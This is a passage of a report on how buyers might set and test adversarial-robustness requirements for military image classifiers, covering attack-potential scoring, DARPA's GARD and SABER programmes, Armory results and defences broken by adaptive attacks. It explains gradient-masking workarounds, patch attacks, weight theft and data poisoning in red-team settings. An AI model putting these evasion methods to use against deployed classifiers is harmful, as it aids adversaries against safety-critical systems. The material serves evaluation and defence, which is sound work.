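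The evaluator scores an attack on five factors: the time it takes, the expertise, the knowledge of the product, the window of opportunity (how much access the attacker needs), and the equipment. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body that sets standards for secure chips, lists the ranges. Time earns up to 19 points, for attacks taking more than six months. Expertise earns up to 8, knowledge up to 11 and opportunity up to 10. Equipment earns up to 9 in the car industry's version of the scale, which *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026) sets out. The total then determines the level:

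| Total points | Attacker needed | Strongest attacker the product resists |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | Basic |
| 14–19 | Moderate | Enhanced-Basic |
| 20–24 | High | Moderate |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | High |

The easiest attack that works determines the product's rating. Evaluators also exclude attacks well above the claimed level. FMV, the Swedish defence agency whose certification body oversees such evaluations, notes that a Basic-level evaluation would not cover attacks that require a Moderate attacker.

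Suppose an enemy wants a paint pattern that makes the invented classifier mistake a missile launcher for a lorry. The points below come from the published scale, but the choice of category for each factor is a judgement.

| Factor | No access to the model, so the attacker builds a substitute | The model's weights have leaked online | Another unit copies the finished pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Six months: 17 | One month: 4 | One day: 0 |
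| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Expert: 6 | Layman: 0 |
| Knowledge | Public: 0 | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Opportunity | Unlimited, on its own vehicles: 0 | Unlimited: 0 | Unlimited: 0 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| Total | 23 | 10 | 0 |

While the weights are secret, only an attacker rated High can carry out the attack, so the developer could still claim that the classifier resists a Moderate one. After a leak, it resists only a Basic attacker. Once the pattern circulates, it does not resist even a Basic attacker, although the classifier and the pattern are unchanged.

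*Automotive Hardware Attacks* describes the same effect for cars. The first attacker may spend months studying a chip, while a follower needs only the published procedure and the same equipment. Publication can lower the points for time and expertise by up to 16, and the medium and low bands of the car scale are only 6 and 5 points wide. The scale also exaggerates some differences, since the points for time rise from 4 at one month to 17 at six. Common Criteria says its own example values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for each technology.

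The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020) scores finding an attack separately from carrying it out, because somebody may publish a script. A buyer of AI would want both scores. But the smartcard method then adds them, so an attack that scores 20 for finding and 0 for carrying out gets the same total as one that scores 10 for each. The first is much worse for an army with a thousand drones running the same model. GlobalPlatform describes the scaling of attacks as "catastrophic" in its slides.

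### Attempts to score attacks on machine learning

Several groups have tried attack-potential scoring, or something close to it, on machine learning. The most direct attempt is *Security of the Image Processing Pipeline for Camera-based Sensing in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), which rates published attacks on the cameras of self-driving cars on the car industry's scale. It scores the knowledge factor from each paper's threat model (white-box, grey-box or black-box). It leaves out time, the factor with the most points, on the grounds that most of the attacks exploit hardware features, which would distort the factor's meaning.

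Mapping threat models to points also conflicts with robustness testing. An attack that needs secret knowledge scores as harder, so a white-box attack looks less threatening on this scale than a black-box one, even though testers have good reason to prefer white-box attacks. Both approaches are reasonable, because the test estimates how badly the classifier could do and the score estimates how much effort an enemy would need to make it fail that badly. A contract that used the score to excuse a poor white-box result would depend on the weights staying secret.

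*Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (2021) shows a similar preference. It weights the severity of attacks by expert judgement, which put the most emphasis on what the attacker must know and have access to, ahead of the attack's impact or success rate. Black-box evasion attacks therefore ranked among the most severe. Poisoning ranked fairly low despite its impact, because the attacker needs write access to the training data.

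Hub France IA's *Analysis of attacks on AI systems* (2026), a white paper written with the French cybersecurity centre Campus Cyber, uses a simpler scale. It scores time, resources, expertise, knowledge and access from 1 (hard for the attacker) to 3 (easy) and takes the average. In its example, corrupting the data on which a public chatbot retrains itself scores 3 on all five. The white paper calls its time score "particularly fragile" because an attack that took a day three years ago may now take less.

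Averaging is the bigger problem for acceptance. An attack that needs administrator rights scores 1 for access. If it is otherwise as easy as possible, its average is (3 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 1)/5 = 2.6, which the white paper's rounding rule raises to 3, "easy", even though nobody without administrator rights can carry it out. Adding points, as Common Criteria does, has a milder version of the same fault.

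None of these scores can replace measurement. An expert can estimate how many months it takes to reverse-engineer a chip, but testers have to run an attack to find the share of images on which it succeeds. *Attack Tree Analysis for Adversarial Evasion Attacks* (2023) uses attack trees, which are diagrams that break an attacker's goal into the steps needed to reach it. It separates the machine-learning steps, whose error rates come from experiments, from conventional steps such as breaking into a computer. *FRAME* (2025) also keeps success rate separate from feasibility and impact at first, but then combines all three into one risk score. A buyer would do better to keep them separate. For software attacks, testers can also measure much of the effort directly, in attempts and money.

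### What carries over to AI

The division of labour in body armour testing is the most useful part to copy. DOT&E set the sample, the confidence level and the definition of a failure for the whole department, and let the people who would face the threat choose it. An equivalent rule for AI could set how testers calculate robust accuracy and let each program office choose the attacker to test against, as long as it states the choice.

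The sampling plan also carries over to classifiers, which are cheaper to test. Testing destroys plates, so the sample of 60 was a compromise with the budget and the capacity of the test ranges. The National Research Council calculated that demonstrating 97.5% resistance instead of 90% could take 6,000 plates with up to 134 failures. A sample that large is impractical for armour but ordinary for a classifier, at least when the attack is digital. A test with painted vehicles would face practical limits closer to those of armour testing.

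Common Criteria has a scale for attacker effort and an evaluator who searches for weaknesses, neither of which the armour protocol needs. But it has no pass rate, so a product fails if the evaluator finds one exploitable flaw within the claimed level. That rule is too strict for an image classifier, which will nearly always misread some image that an attacker has altered. A buyer would need to combine the two approaches, for example by capping the share of images that the classifier may misread under attacks below a stated effort.

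### What does not carry over

Armour testers make some effort to hit a plate where it is weakest. They place one shot near the edge of most plates, and they X-ray the plates they have dropped and fire first at the worst crack. A rifleman in battle can't target a plate's flaws this way, but someone with a copy of a classifier can find and exploit its weaknesses for every image.

The named threat also stays the same in armour testing. A 7.62 × 63 mm armour-piercing round, the largest small-arms threat in the council's account of the plates' record, will not hit harder at the same velocity in ten years. An enemy can bring a bigger gun, but the buyer can name and test that as a different threat. An attack on a model, however, can improve without exceeding the stated perturbation budget. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (2020) adds that attackers reconsider their options as defences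 improve and may turn to methods they had dismissed. A defence that does not adapt may therefore give a false sense of security.

The largest difference is that an attack on a model can be reused. Armour plates vary, so a bullet that gets through one plate is weak evidence about the next, and 90% resistance means that about one hit in ten gets through. Every copy of a model is identical, so an attack that works on one copy can be reused against the others. Suppose a classifier resists 90% of the paint patterns an enemy might design, and the enemy can test patterns on a captured drone. If the patterns succeed or fail independently, the chance that the first 22 all fail is 0.098, the same figure that gave the armour buyer 90% confidence. The enemy therefore has a 90% chance of finding a pattern that works within 22 tries, and can then paint it on every launcher.

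A buyer can retrain a model but can't repair a plate that is already in the field. However, the retrained model is a new product, so the old test result no longer applies. Armour buyers check for changes in production by testing samples from each lot. DOT&E's proposed plan sampled 8 to 32 plates, depending on lot size. An AI buyer would need a similar test for every update, with a new search for adversarial patterns, because a model trained to recognise the old pattern will pass a test that uses only that one.

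## DARPA's GARD programme: robustness targets written as numbers

In February 2019 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA (the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency), published *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)*, an invitation to bid for research contracts that set numerical targets for how well an AI system should resist attack. DARPA planned a four-year programme in which some teams would invent defences and another would build the software to test them. It wanted defences that worked against broad classes of attack, since most existing ones stopped only particular attacks. It described the field as increasingly pessimistic that defenders could keep up with attackers.

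GARD funded research, so its numbers were goals for scientists, and no delivery depended on meeting them. They are still useful to a buyer because they show what happens when someone turns "withstands attack" into a formula.

### Four accuracies and two ratios

GARD's formulas use four measurements of accuracy on the same task:

- $N$: no attack, no defence
- $P$: under attack, no defence
- $B$: under attack, with an existing "baseline" defence
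- $M$: under attack, with the new defence

DARPA combined them into the Defense Figure of Merit (DFOM) and the Defense Improvement over Baseline Defense (DIBD):

$$\text{DFOM}=\frac{M-P}{N-P}\qquad\qquad \text{DIBD}=\frac{M-P}{B-P}$$

When an attack lowers a model's accuracy, DFOM is the share of that loss the new defence recovers, from 0 for none of it to 1 for all of it. DIBD compares the new defence's gain with the baseline's, so a score above 1 beats the baseline. DARPA's example of a baseline was the "Madry defense", now usually called adversarial training, in which developers train the model on images they have already attacked.

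In each phase a team had to exceed both the DFOM target and the DIBD target for its type of input:

| Phase | DFOM, every type of input | DIBD, images | DIBD, sound and video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 (12 months) | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Phase 2 (18 months) | 0.7 | 2 | 10 |
| Phase 3 (18 months) | 0.95 | 3 | 100 |

A hypothetical classifier identifies 90% of vehicles correctly without an attack and 10% under one. Adversarial training, the baseline defence, raises accuracy under attack to 34%, and a new defence raises it to 67%. The attack lowers accuracy by 80 points and the new defence recovers 57 of them, so DFOM is 57/80, or 0.71. The baseline recovers 24, so DIBD is 57/24, or 2.4. The new defence passes phase 2 for images.

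Now change only the attack:

| Invented test | $N$ | $P$ | $B$ | $M$ | DFOM | DIBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original attack | 90 | 10 | 34 | 67 | 0.71 | 2.4 |
| Weaker attack | 90 | 70 | 76 | 86 | 0.80 | 2.7 |
| Attack adapted to the new defence | 90 | 10 | 34 | 30 | 0.25 | 0.8 |

The same defence looks better on both measures against the weaker attack. (The figure of 76 is based on the assumption that the baseline again recovers 30% of the loss.) Against the adapted attack, it fails even the phase 1 standard and does worse than the baseline. Many defences lose most of their score against adapted attacks because they obstruct the usual method of searching for an attack without removing the weakness.

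DARPA saw part of this problem. It listed a simpler measure, $N-M$, the accuracy still lost with the defence in place, and warned that "this quantity can be gamed by use of a weak attack and weak defense". In the table, the classifier with the good defence loses 23 points under the original attack. A classifier with no defence loses only 20 under the weaker attack, so it looks better by $N-M$. DFOM avoids this error because it gives a useless defence 0 under any attack. But DFOM can still rise when the attack weakens, and DARPA put its warning only beside $N-M$.

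Both ratios also omit things a buyer needs to know. Like attack success rate, DFOM can give a poor classifier a high score. For example, $N=50$, $P=10$ and $M=40$ give 0.75, which is higher than the 0.71 above. Neither ratio includes the new defence's accuracy without an attack. A defence that scores 67% with or without an attack gets the same DFOM as one that scores 90% normally and 67% under attack, though almost any air force would prefer the second. The ratios are better suited to a research agency comparing progress on different problems than to a purchase contract.

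### Targets that depend on a weak baseline

No defence can be expected to do better under attack than the undefended system does without one, so in practice $M$ stops at $N$ and DIBD can't exceed

$$\frac{N-P}{B-P}$$

A DIBD of 100, which phase 3 required for sound and video, is therefore possible only if the baseline recovers less than 1% of the lost accuracy. With $N=90$ and $P=10$, $B$ must be below 10.8. On a test of 1,000 recordings, the baseline would get fewer than eight more right than a system with no defence.

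DARPA probably chose such a high figure because there was so little to compare with. It noted that the literature contained no physical attacks or defences for audio, and that machine-learning tools for video were limited. But the target becomes impossible to meet once somebody publishes a reasonably good baseline, however good the new defence is. The image target of 3 has the same problem to a lesser degree, since it can't be met if the baseline recovers a third of the loss.

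The choice of baseline also affects the score. In the worked example, replacing adversarial training with a weaker baseline that reaches only 16% would raise DIBD from 2.4 to 9.5 without any change to the new defence. A contract that requires "twice the improvement of the standard defence" has to specify that defence, its settings and who builds it.

### What a pass would have meant

A buyer should copy GARD's separation of defence building from testing. To avoid a conflict of interest, DARPA barred any organisation that won a contract to build defences from also winning the testbed contract. A separate government evaluator designed the test scenarios and ran the evaluations. The testbed team also implemented the baseline defences. This matters because a defence builder would gain from making its own baseline weak.

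Other rules limited what a good score could show. GARD relied "exclusively on published attacks", and DARPA put it out of scope for defence builders to develop new ones for their research. Published attacks can still test new defences. Projected gradient descent, for example, computes a fresh set of changes for each model, so an evaluator with the weights can run it against a defence that has just been built. The testbed team could also adapt published attacks to a scenario, for example to make them work on physical objects. But these tests could miss a weakness that only a not-yet-invented attack would exploit. A research programme can wait for such an attack to be published, but an enemy who invents one has no reason to publish it.

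Teams also got "ample notice" of the scenarios before each evaluation, and DARPA invited them to discuss which ones to use. The government could revise the list of attacks, but planned to do so in advance. Advance notice makes sense when the aim is to help researchers improve, but in an acceptance test it would let a supplier prepare for the listed attacks and neglect the rest.

DARPA also planned to strengthen the attacker, adding black-box attacks and more resources in phase 2, then white-box attacks and still more resources in phase 3. So a defence with a DFOM of 0.71 in phase 2 could be very different from one with the same DFOM in phase 3.

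DARPA called GARD basic research, excluded attacks on military systems and the use of military datasets, and said that scenarios would not imitate any particular weapon system. Meeting the targets would therefore have supported a claim about ordinary photographs, sound recordings and videos, though each phase was to include at least one scenario in the physical world.

DARPA also recognised that scores vary with the images drawn, and required each target to lie "in the 90th percentile" of results from random samples. This could mean two things. On the strict reading, 90% of samples must beat the target. On the literal reading, the 90th-percentile score must beat it, so a defence can pass if only its best tenth of samples do. If the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.08, a defence needs an average DFOM of about 0.80 to pass phase 2 on the strict reading and 0.60 on the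 literal one. The armour protocol avoided this ambiguity by specifying the confidence level and the method of calculation.

Even clearly missing a target had no fixed consequence. DARPA said it would weigh whether a defence met its goal against other measures, such as the computation required, energy use and the access the attacker needed. It gave the example of a defence that beats its target but takes too much computation to be practical. That is sensible for research, but a supplier needs to know before bidding whether missing a target means rejection.

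### What Armory measured

Two Six Technologies developed the testbed, Armory. Each test in it combines a dataset, a model, an attack with its settings and, optionally, a defence. DARPA (2021) announced Armory's public release in December 2021 along with the other tools, including IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library of attacks and defences that began outside GARD, and Google's "test dummies", deliberately broken defences that researchers can practise on. Bruce Draper, who then managed GARD, compared the approach to cryptography, where letting outsiders try to break systems has improved the technology.

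Armory's documentation includes baseline results with real values of $N$, $P$ and sometimes $B$. One baseline is for a classifier, similar to the vehicle classifier, that sorts overhead images into 45 classes. Its accuracy is 93% without an attack, 23% when the attacker adds a patch to the images and 6% when the attacker alters pixels throughout them.

The measured robustness of an object detector, which has to find objects as well as name them, can depend heavily on which published attack is used to test it. Detectors are usually scored by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards finding the objects without raising false alarms. In Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations*, an undefended detector on simulated overhead images scores 0.65 without an attack, 0.43 under an attack called Robust DPatch, and 0.05 under one called Adversarial Patch.

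The same page has street-level results that bear out the worked example. One detector uses both colour and depth, and on 20 test images it scores 0.90 without an attack. Under Robust DPatch it falls to 0.81, and a defended version gets 0.89. Under Adversarial Patch it falls to 0.50, and the defended version gets 0.57. GARD's formula gives

$$\frac{0.89-0.81}{0.90-0.81}\approx 0.89 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0.57-0.50}{0.90-0.50}\approx 0.18$$

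The same defence beats the phase 2 target for DFOM under the weaker attack but misses the phase 1 target under the stronger one.

DIBD works less well on real data. DARPA had suggested adversarial training as the baseline, but Armory's *Scenarios* lists compression for most image and video tests. Saving an image as a JPEG discards fine detail, which can remove some of an attacker's changes, but often it doesn't help. Armory's *xView Object Detection Baseline Evaluation (Updated July 2021)* (2021) tested a detector on real overhead images with two attacks and three patch sizes. In four of the six combinations, the detector scored lower with compression than with no defence. $B$ is then below $P$, so the denominator of DIBD is negative.

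In one of those four cases $N$ is 0.284, $P$ is 0.184 and $B$ is 0.146. A perfect defence would have a DIBD of −2.6, while a terrible one that lowered the score to 0.05 would have a DIBD of +3.5, above the phase 3 target. The terrible defence could be identified by its negative DFOM, but the perfect one would still miss the DIBD target.

When the baseline helps slightly, even a perfect defence may score too low to meet the target. Armory's *CARLA Video Tracking Baseline Evaluation* gives success rates for software that follows a pedestrian through simulated video. On the development videos, $N$ is 0.57, $P$ is 0.15 and $B$ is 0.20, so a perfect defence would score 8.4, short of the 10 that phase 2 required. On the test videos, the baseline's advantage shrinks to 0.02 and the maximum score rises to 19. Because the published figures have only two decimal places, that maximum could be anywhere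 from about 13 to 38, but all of these values are far below 100.

Armory's developers also used different software versions for the two sets of videos, 0.15.2 for the development results and 0.15.4 for the test results. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of armory-testbed*, the version in between introduced an improved video-tracking attack. A contract that names an attack should also name the software version, because a change of version between signature and delivery could make the test harder or easier.

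Armory's testers never ran a strong attack on some of the baselines. For the classifier of overhead images, they used a transfer attack, making the altered images on the undefended model and then showing them to the defended one. For several detectors, they have no defended result under Adversarial Patch, the more damaging attack, because it needs gradients and their software couldn't compute them through the compression step. A new defence tested with a white-box attack would look unfairly bad beside a baseline tested only with a transfer attack, so a ratio like DIBD is fair only if both defences faced equally strong attacks.

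These simulated-video and simulated-image tests are also small, with between 15 and 31 cases. Even a system that passed 20 cases out of 20 would support only a claim of at least about an 86% pass rate at 95% confidence. Armory is meant to be rerun on larger sets, which a supplier and buyer could do, but the published figures should be treated only as illustrations.

### Fixed patches and movable ones

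The GARD team at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, produced datasets for physical attacks. *APRICOT* (2019) describes the first, a collection of photographs of real scenes containing printed patches designed to make three particular detectors report objects that weren't there. The collection has 1,011 photographs of 60 patches, according to *Segment and Complete* (2021), which uses it to test a method for finding and removing patches.

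Any developer can run the same test on photographs like these without a printer or a field, but the patches in them cannot change in response to a new defence. The testers addressed this with a second dataset, Dynamic APRICOT, which has green boards in place of printed patches and includes measurements of the lighting. Software can draw any pattern onto a board as if it were printed there, so a tester can design a new patch for each defence and still use the same photographs, taken at three distances, three heights and three angles.

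In Armory's *Dapricot Baseline Evaluation*, the stronger of two attacks made the detector report the attacker's chosen object 99% of the time, with or without JPEG compression as a defence. The weaker attack succeeded 56% of the time without compression and 61% with it. This seems the best design in GARD to copy for an acceptance test of camouflage, since it costs far less than painting vehicles and lets the attack adapt. The light and ink are simulated, so a buyer would want to print a sample of the successful patches and check them outdoors.

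### No published score against the targets

Armory's release notes label an October 2023 version as made for GARD's eighth evaluation, which suggests the programme ran at least eight. In March 2024 DARPA's Matt Turek said that GARD had "built state-of-the-art defenses" against both physical attacks and added noise (DefenseScoop, *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*, 2024), but he gave no figures. The Pentagon requested $10 million for the programme for fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, because the work was ending.

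DARPA does not appear to have published any team's DFOM or DIBD, or said whether anyone met a target in any phase. The public record therefore doesn't show whether a DFOM of 0.95 was realistic for images. With the worked example's $N$ and $P$, it would mean at least 86% accuracy under attack, four points below the accuracy without one. It is also unclear whether DARPA kept the targets, though the flaws in DIBD would be a good reason to drop that metric. Buyers would still benefit from knowing which targets the best-funded defences reached, since that would be the obvious starting point for setting a realistic threshold.

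### Where the tools went

GARD left behind software and data. DARPA passed some of the tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which runs a collection of testing software called JATIC. The CDAO slide deck *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* lists Armory and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox among JATIC's tools. CDAO limited JATIC to testing models on their own, starting with image classification and object detection, and left tests of whole systems to others. IBM has since built HEART, an extension of its Adversarial Robustness Toolbox that fits JATIC's conventions. NIST offers a separate open-source testbed called Dioptra.

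CDAO wants testers without machine-learning expertise to reach an "~80-90% solution", which is a reasonable goal for most kinds of testing. For robustness, the missing part probably includes attacks designed for a particular defence, which a library can't supply ready-made. Shared tools do help with the routine part. If a supplier and a buyer can run the same attack with the same settings, the supplier can find out before delivery whether its system will fail, and the buyer can check the supplier's claim in an afternoon.

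In May 2022 DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, summarised the programme on its website in *GARD* (2022). In a manual two and a half years later, the office asked for robustness against adversarial inputs but did not adopt GARD's ratios or any other formula for it.

DOT&E also sponsored its own prototype. *Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Test Harness* (Freeman, Adams and colleagues, 2024) describes a framework for testing different types of model, which the team tried on classifiers of radio signals and on language models. They found the classifiers fairly straightforward to test, because plenty of open-source software exists, but concluded that language models and complete systems need more research. They also recommended that the department build private datasets for testing language models, since developers will probably train on anything public, a weakness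 that GARD's public testbed shares.

### SABER: attacking whole vehicles

In March 2025 DARPA announced a programme that starts where GARD stopped, with military systems. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025) asked for teams to attack autonomous ground vehicles and drones in realistic exercises. According to the agency's programme page, the armed forces could deploy these systems within one to three years.

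DARPA justifies the programme by arguing that laboratory research gives attackers too much help. Most studies let attackers edit the model's input directly and give them its weights. On a battlefield, attackers have to obtain the weights themselves, and an adversarial patch has to work in glare and bad weather while the camera and target move. DARPA treats laboratory results as an upper bound on what attacks can do, and says nobody knows how close real attacks come to it.

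The National Academies committee doubted that attacks needing full access were practical, while Carlini and colleagues wanted defenders to assume attackers have full knowledge. SABER could provide evidence on this disagreement. Its announcement ruled out giving the red team any credentials, pre-installed backdoors or model weights before the exercise. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) then added that the exercises would try white-box, gray-box, black-box and "hidden-box" access, with less information at each step. If DARPA publishes how much damage the team does at each level, a buyer could judge how much a white-box test overstates the danger.

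The red team may use printed patterns, hacking, electronic interference or a combination. For instance, it could break into a vehicle's computer, copy the model's weights and use them to design a better patch. DARPA also allows it to alter the weights or the sensor input so that the vehicle steers wrongly, but not to seize the steering directly without touching the AI. The red team may poison the data used for retraining, and the exercises include a working retraining pipeline. Generative AI is excluded.

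Each of the two exercises lasts nine months and includes week-long experiments in months one, three, six and nine. In the first exercise, the red team tries to slow down a ground vehicle on its way to a destination. In the second, it tries to make small rotary-wing drones fail on missions such as reconnaissance. The opening experiment uses only existing tools and provides a baseline.

DARPA scores the red team with a formula called AI Red Team Effectiveness (ARTE). Let $R$ be the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without one. A vehicle that averages 10 km/h normally and 6 km/h under attack has an $R$ of 0.6. $T$ and $C$ are the time and cost of generating and delivering the attack, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the $\theta$ values are weights that depend on the setting:

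$$\text{ARTE}=\frac{1}{\theta_R R+\theta_T T+\theta_C C}$$

(DARPA writes $P$ for $R$, but $P$ has a different meaning in GARD.) The targets for ARTE are 10% above the baseline by month three, 20% by month six and 40% by month nine.

ARTE measures the attackers, so a buyer can't read the vehicle's robustness from it. Suppose the weights are 0.5 for $R$ and 0.25 each for $T$ and $C$, and that all three measures are 0.8 in the first experiment. ARTE is then 1.25, and the month-nine target is 1.75. The red team can reach the target by slowing the vehicle to 34% of its normal speed, or by leaving it at 80% and cutting both the time and cost of the attack from 0.8 to 0.34. With these weights, an instant and free attack with no effect would score 2.0 and beat the target. DARPA plans to set the weights for each exercise and can choose ones that prevent this, but then scores from the ground vehicle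 and the drones won't be comparable.

The parts of the formula are more useful to a buyer than the total. An acceptance criterion could require the vehicle to keep at least 80% of its normal speed against a red team with a stated time, budget and level of access. This is much like a Common Criteria level plus a pass rate, and SABER is designed to measure every quantity in it.

DARPA expects the red team to improve by 40% in eight months against the same kind of vehicle. It has said that making the vehicles more robust isn't part of the programme, although the red team will share what it learns with their operators. If the improvement comes from doing more damage, a vehicle that met an 80% threshold in the first experiment could fail the same test in the last one. A buyer would therefore need to know how experienced the red team was when the system passed.

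SABER is now under way. BidPulsar's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) lists a $4.7 million award to Lockheed Martin dated 1 February 2026. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports a $3.9 million award to BAE Systems. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. The BAE contract runs until the end of January 2028, and HigherGov (2026) records 51 bids for the work.

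If DARPA counts February 2026 as the first month, its original schedule has the ground-vehicle exercise running from June 2026 to February 2027 and the drone exercise from March to November 2027. DARPA doesn't appear to have released any results yet. Participants need a SECRET clearance or higher for the exercises, and DARPA must approve any publication, so a program office may be able to see the figures when its suppliers and the public cannot.

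## Published defences that failed when the attack was adapted to them

Armory's software couldn't compute gradients through JPEG compression, but an enemy would look for a way round that obstacle. Since 2018 researchers have found ways round many published defences for image classifiers, and most of those defences were far less robust than their inventors had measured.

### How a defence can block the search and keep the weakness

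Projected gradient descent finds a harmful input only if the gradient points towards one. A defence can make the gradient useless to the attack without removing the harmful inputs. Researchers call this gradient masking.

An invented classifier takes one pixel as input, with brightness $x$ between 0 and 255. It computes a score $s = 104 - x$ and answers "truck" if the score is positive and "tank" otherwise. The pixel is 100, so the score is 4 and the answer is "truck". The attacker may change the pixel by up to 8. The gradient of the score is −1, so the attacker raises the pixel, and at 104 the answer changes to "tank".

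Now the developer rounds the pixel to the nearest ten before computing the score. Every value from 95 to 104 becomes 100, so a tiny change in the pixel has no effect, the gradient is zero and the search never moves. A tester would record the image as robust. But four of the 17 permitted values, 105 to 108, round to 110, which gives a score of −6 and still fools the classifier into answering "tank".

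Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, called this a shattered gradient and showed how to get past it. The attacker keeps the rounding when computing the answer but ignores it when computing the gradient. The gradient is then −1 again, and the search climbs past 105. This works because a rounded pixel is close to the original.

Athalye and colleagues found two other ways in which a defence's design can make the gradient less useful to an attacker. One is to alter the image at random, which makes the gradient differ on every run. They call such gradients stochastic. Suppose the average gradient for a pixel is 1 and individual values vary around it with a standard deviation of 5. A single run gives the right sign 58% of the time, and an average of 100 runs gives it 98% of the time. Attackers therefore average over many runs, a method called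 expectation over transformation.

Other defences put the image through many rounds of computation before classifying it. Each round multiplies the gradient by a factor, so if 50 rounds each halve it, less than a millionth of a billionth remains and the gradient effectively vanishes. If the rounds enlarge it instead, it explodes. The attacker can get around this by replacing the long computation with a simple approximation when computing the gradient.

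### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues tested all nine defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference, for which the developers claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. The team kept to the limit on pixel changes that each defence's developers had chosen, and assumed that the attacker knew everything except the random numbers the defence would draw at run time. Seven of the nine defences masked their gradients. The team's new attacks defeated six of those seven completely and the other partly.

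One of the six, thermometer encoding, is a more elaborate version of the rounding trick that replaces each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, its developers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy at a budget of about 8/255. Athalye and colleagues reduced that to 30%. Adversarial training alone kept accuracy at 47%, so adding the encoding had made the classifier easier to fool. The classifier never learned to resist a strong attack because its developers had trained it against a comparatively weak one.

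Another defence resized and padded each image at random. Its developers dismissed an attack that averaged over many random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues ran such an attack and cut accuracy from 32.8% to zero, even though they counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the classifier in all ten trials.

Only adversarial training and a variant of it held up, at 47% and 15%. Both figures were modest compared with some of the claims that failed.

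### Thirteen defences whose developers had mostly tried adaptive attacks

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, estimated that developers tested almost none of their defences with adaptive attacks in 2017, a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then attacked thirteen defences, chosen from three leading conferences to cover a range of ideas, and reduced the accuracy of every one. Twelve of the thirteen development teams confirmed the results, and the other did not reply.

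Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to break ensemble diversity, a defence in which several networks vote and are trained to disagree about the wrong answers. Its developers reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack, but at a small perturbation budget of 0.01 and with only ten steps of search. When Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, accuracy fell to 26%. It fell to 20% with 50 steps, 10% with 250 steps, and 7% when they repeated the search three times per image. A different kind of attack, which starts from a badly distorted image and moves back towards the original, reduced accuracy to 5%, and a few repeats of that attack reduced it to zero.

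The software for a defence based on error-correcting codes took the logarithm of a very small number in its last steps, a numerical fault that ruined the gradient. When the team removed those steps and improved the search, accuracy fell from 57% to below 5%.

The k-winners-take-all defence deliberately masks the gradient by keeping only the largest values in each layer. Its developers assumed that no black-box attack could beat a gradient-based one. Tramèr and colleagues estimated the gradient by averaging over 20,000 random changes to the image, and cut accuracy from 50% to 0.16%.

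Some defences kept part of their score. One that mixes each image with others fell from about 57% accuracy to 44%, roughly what the same model achieved without the mixing. One version of a detector built from adversarially trained networks fell from 55% to 37%. According to Tramèr and colleagues, a common mistake was to reuse an adaptive attack that had beaten an earlier defence without changing it to fit the new one.

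### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

The 2024 defence *Ensemble everything everywhere* gives the classifier several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions and combines predictions from several layers of the network. It scored well against AutoAttack, a set of attacks with no settings to tune that *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced. As with earlier robust models, when an attacker altered a blank image to make the model classify it as a cat, the result looked like a cat.

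Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its developers' published code and attacked 100 test images at a perturbation budget of 8/255. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 61.8% under AutoAttack and 54% under projected gradient descent with 500 steps. The team then attacked a copy of the model that combined predictions by plain averaging instead of the defence's own rule. When they transferred the resulting images to the real model, its accuracy fell to 33%. Averaging over the defence's randomness lowered it to 28%, and using more steps, more averaging and a different loss lowered it to 11%.

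| Defence | Claimed robust accuracy | Re-measured |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | 50% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% |
| Ensemble everything everywhere, CIFAR-10 | 62% | 11% |
| Ensemble everything everywhere, CIFAR-100 | 48% | 14% |

(The resizing defence used larger photographs in 1,000 classes, so its row isn't comparable with the others. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes.)

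The first version of this re-evaluation was wrong because of a bug found by Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's developers. The attack ran in several stages, and the program measured each stage's change against the previous stage's output, so the total change could reach ten times the permitted budget. The corrected attack still removed most of the claimed robustness, but a supplier in an acceptance dispute would have been right to reject the first result. Zhang and colleagues now save the altered images to disk and check them with a separate program that is independent of the attack code. An acceptance test should do the same and give the supplier the images.

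### Image defences in 2025 and 2026

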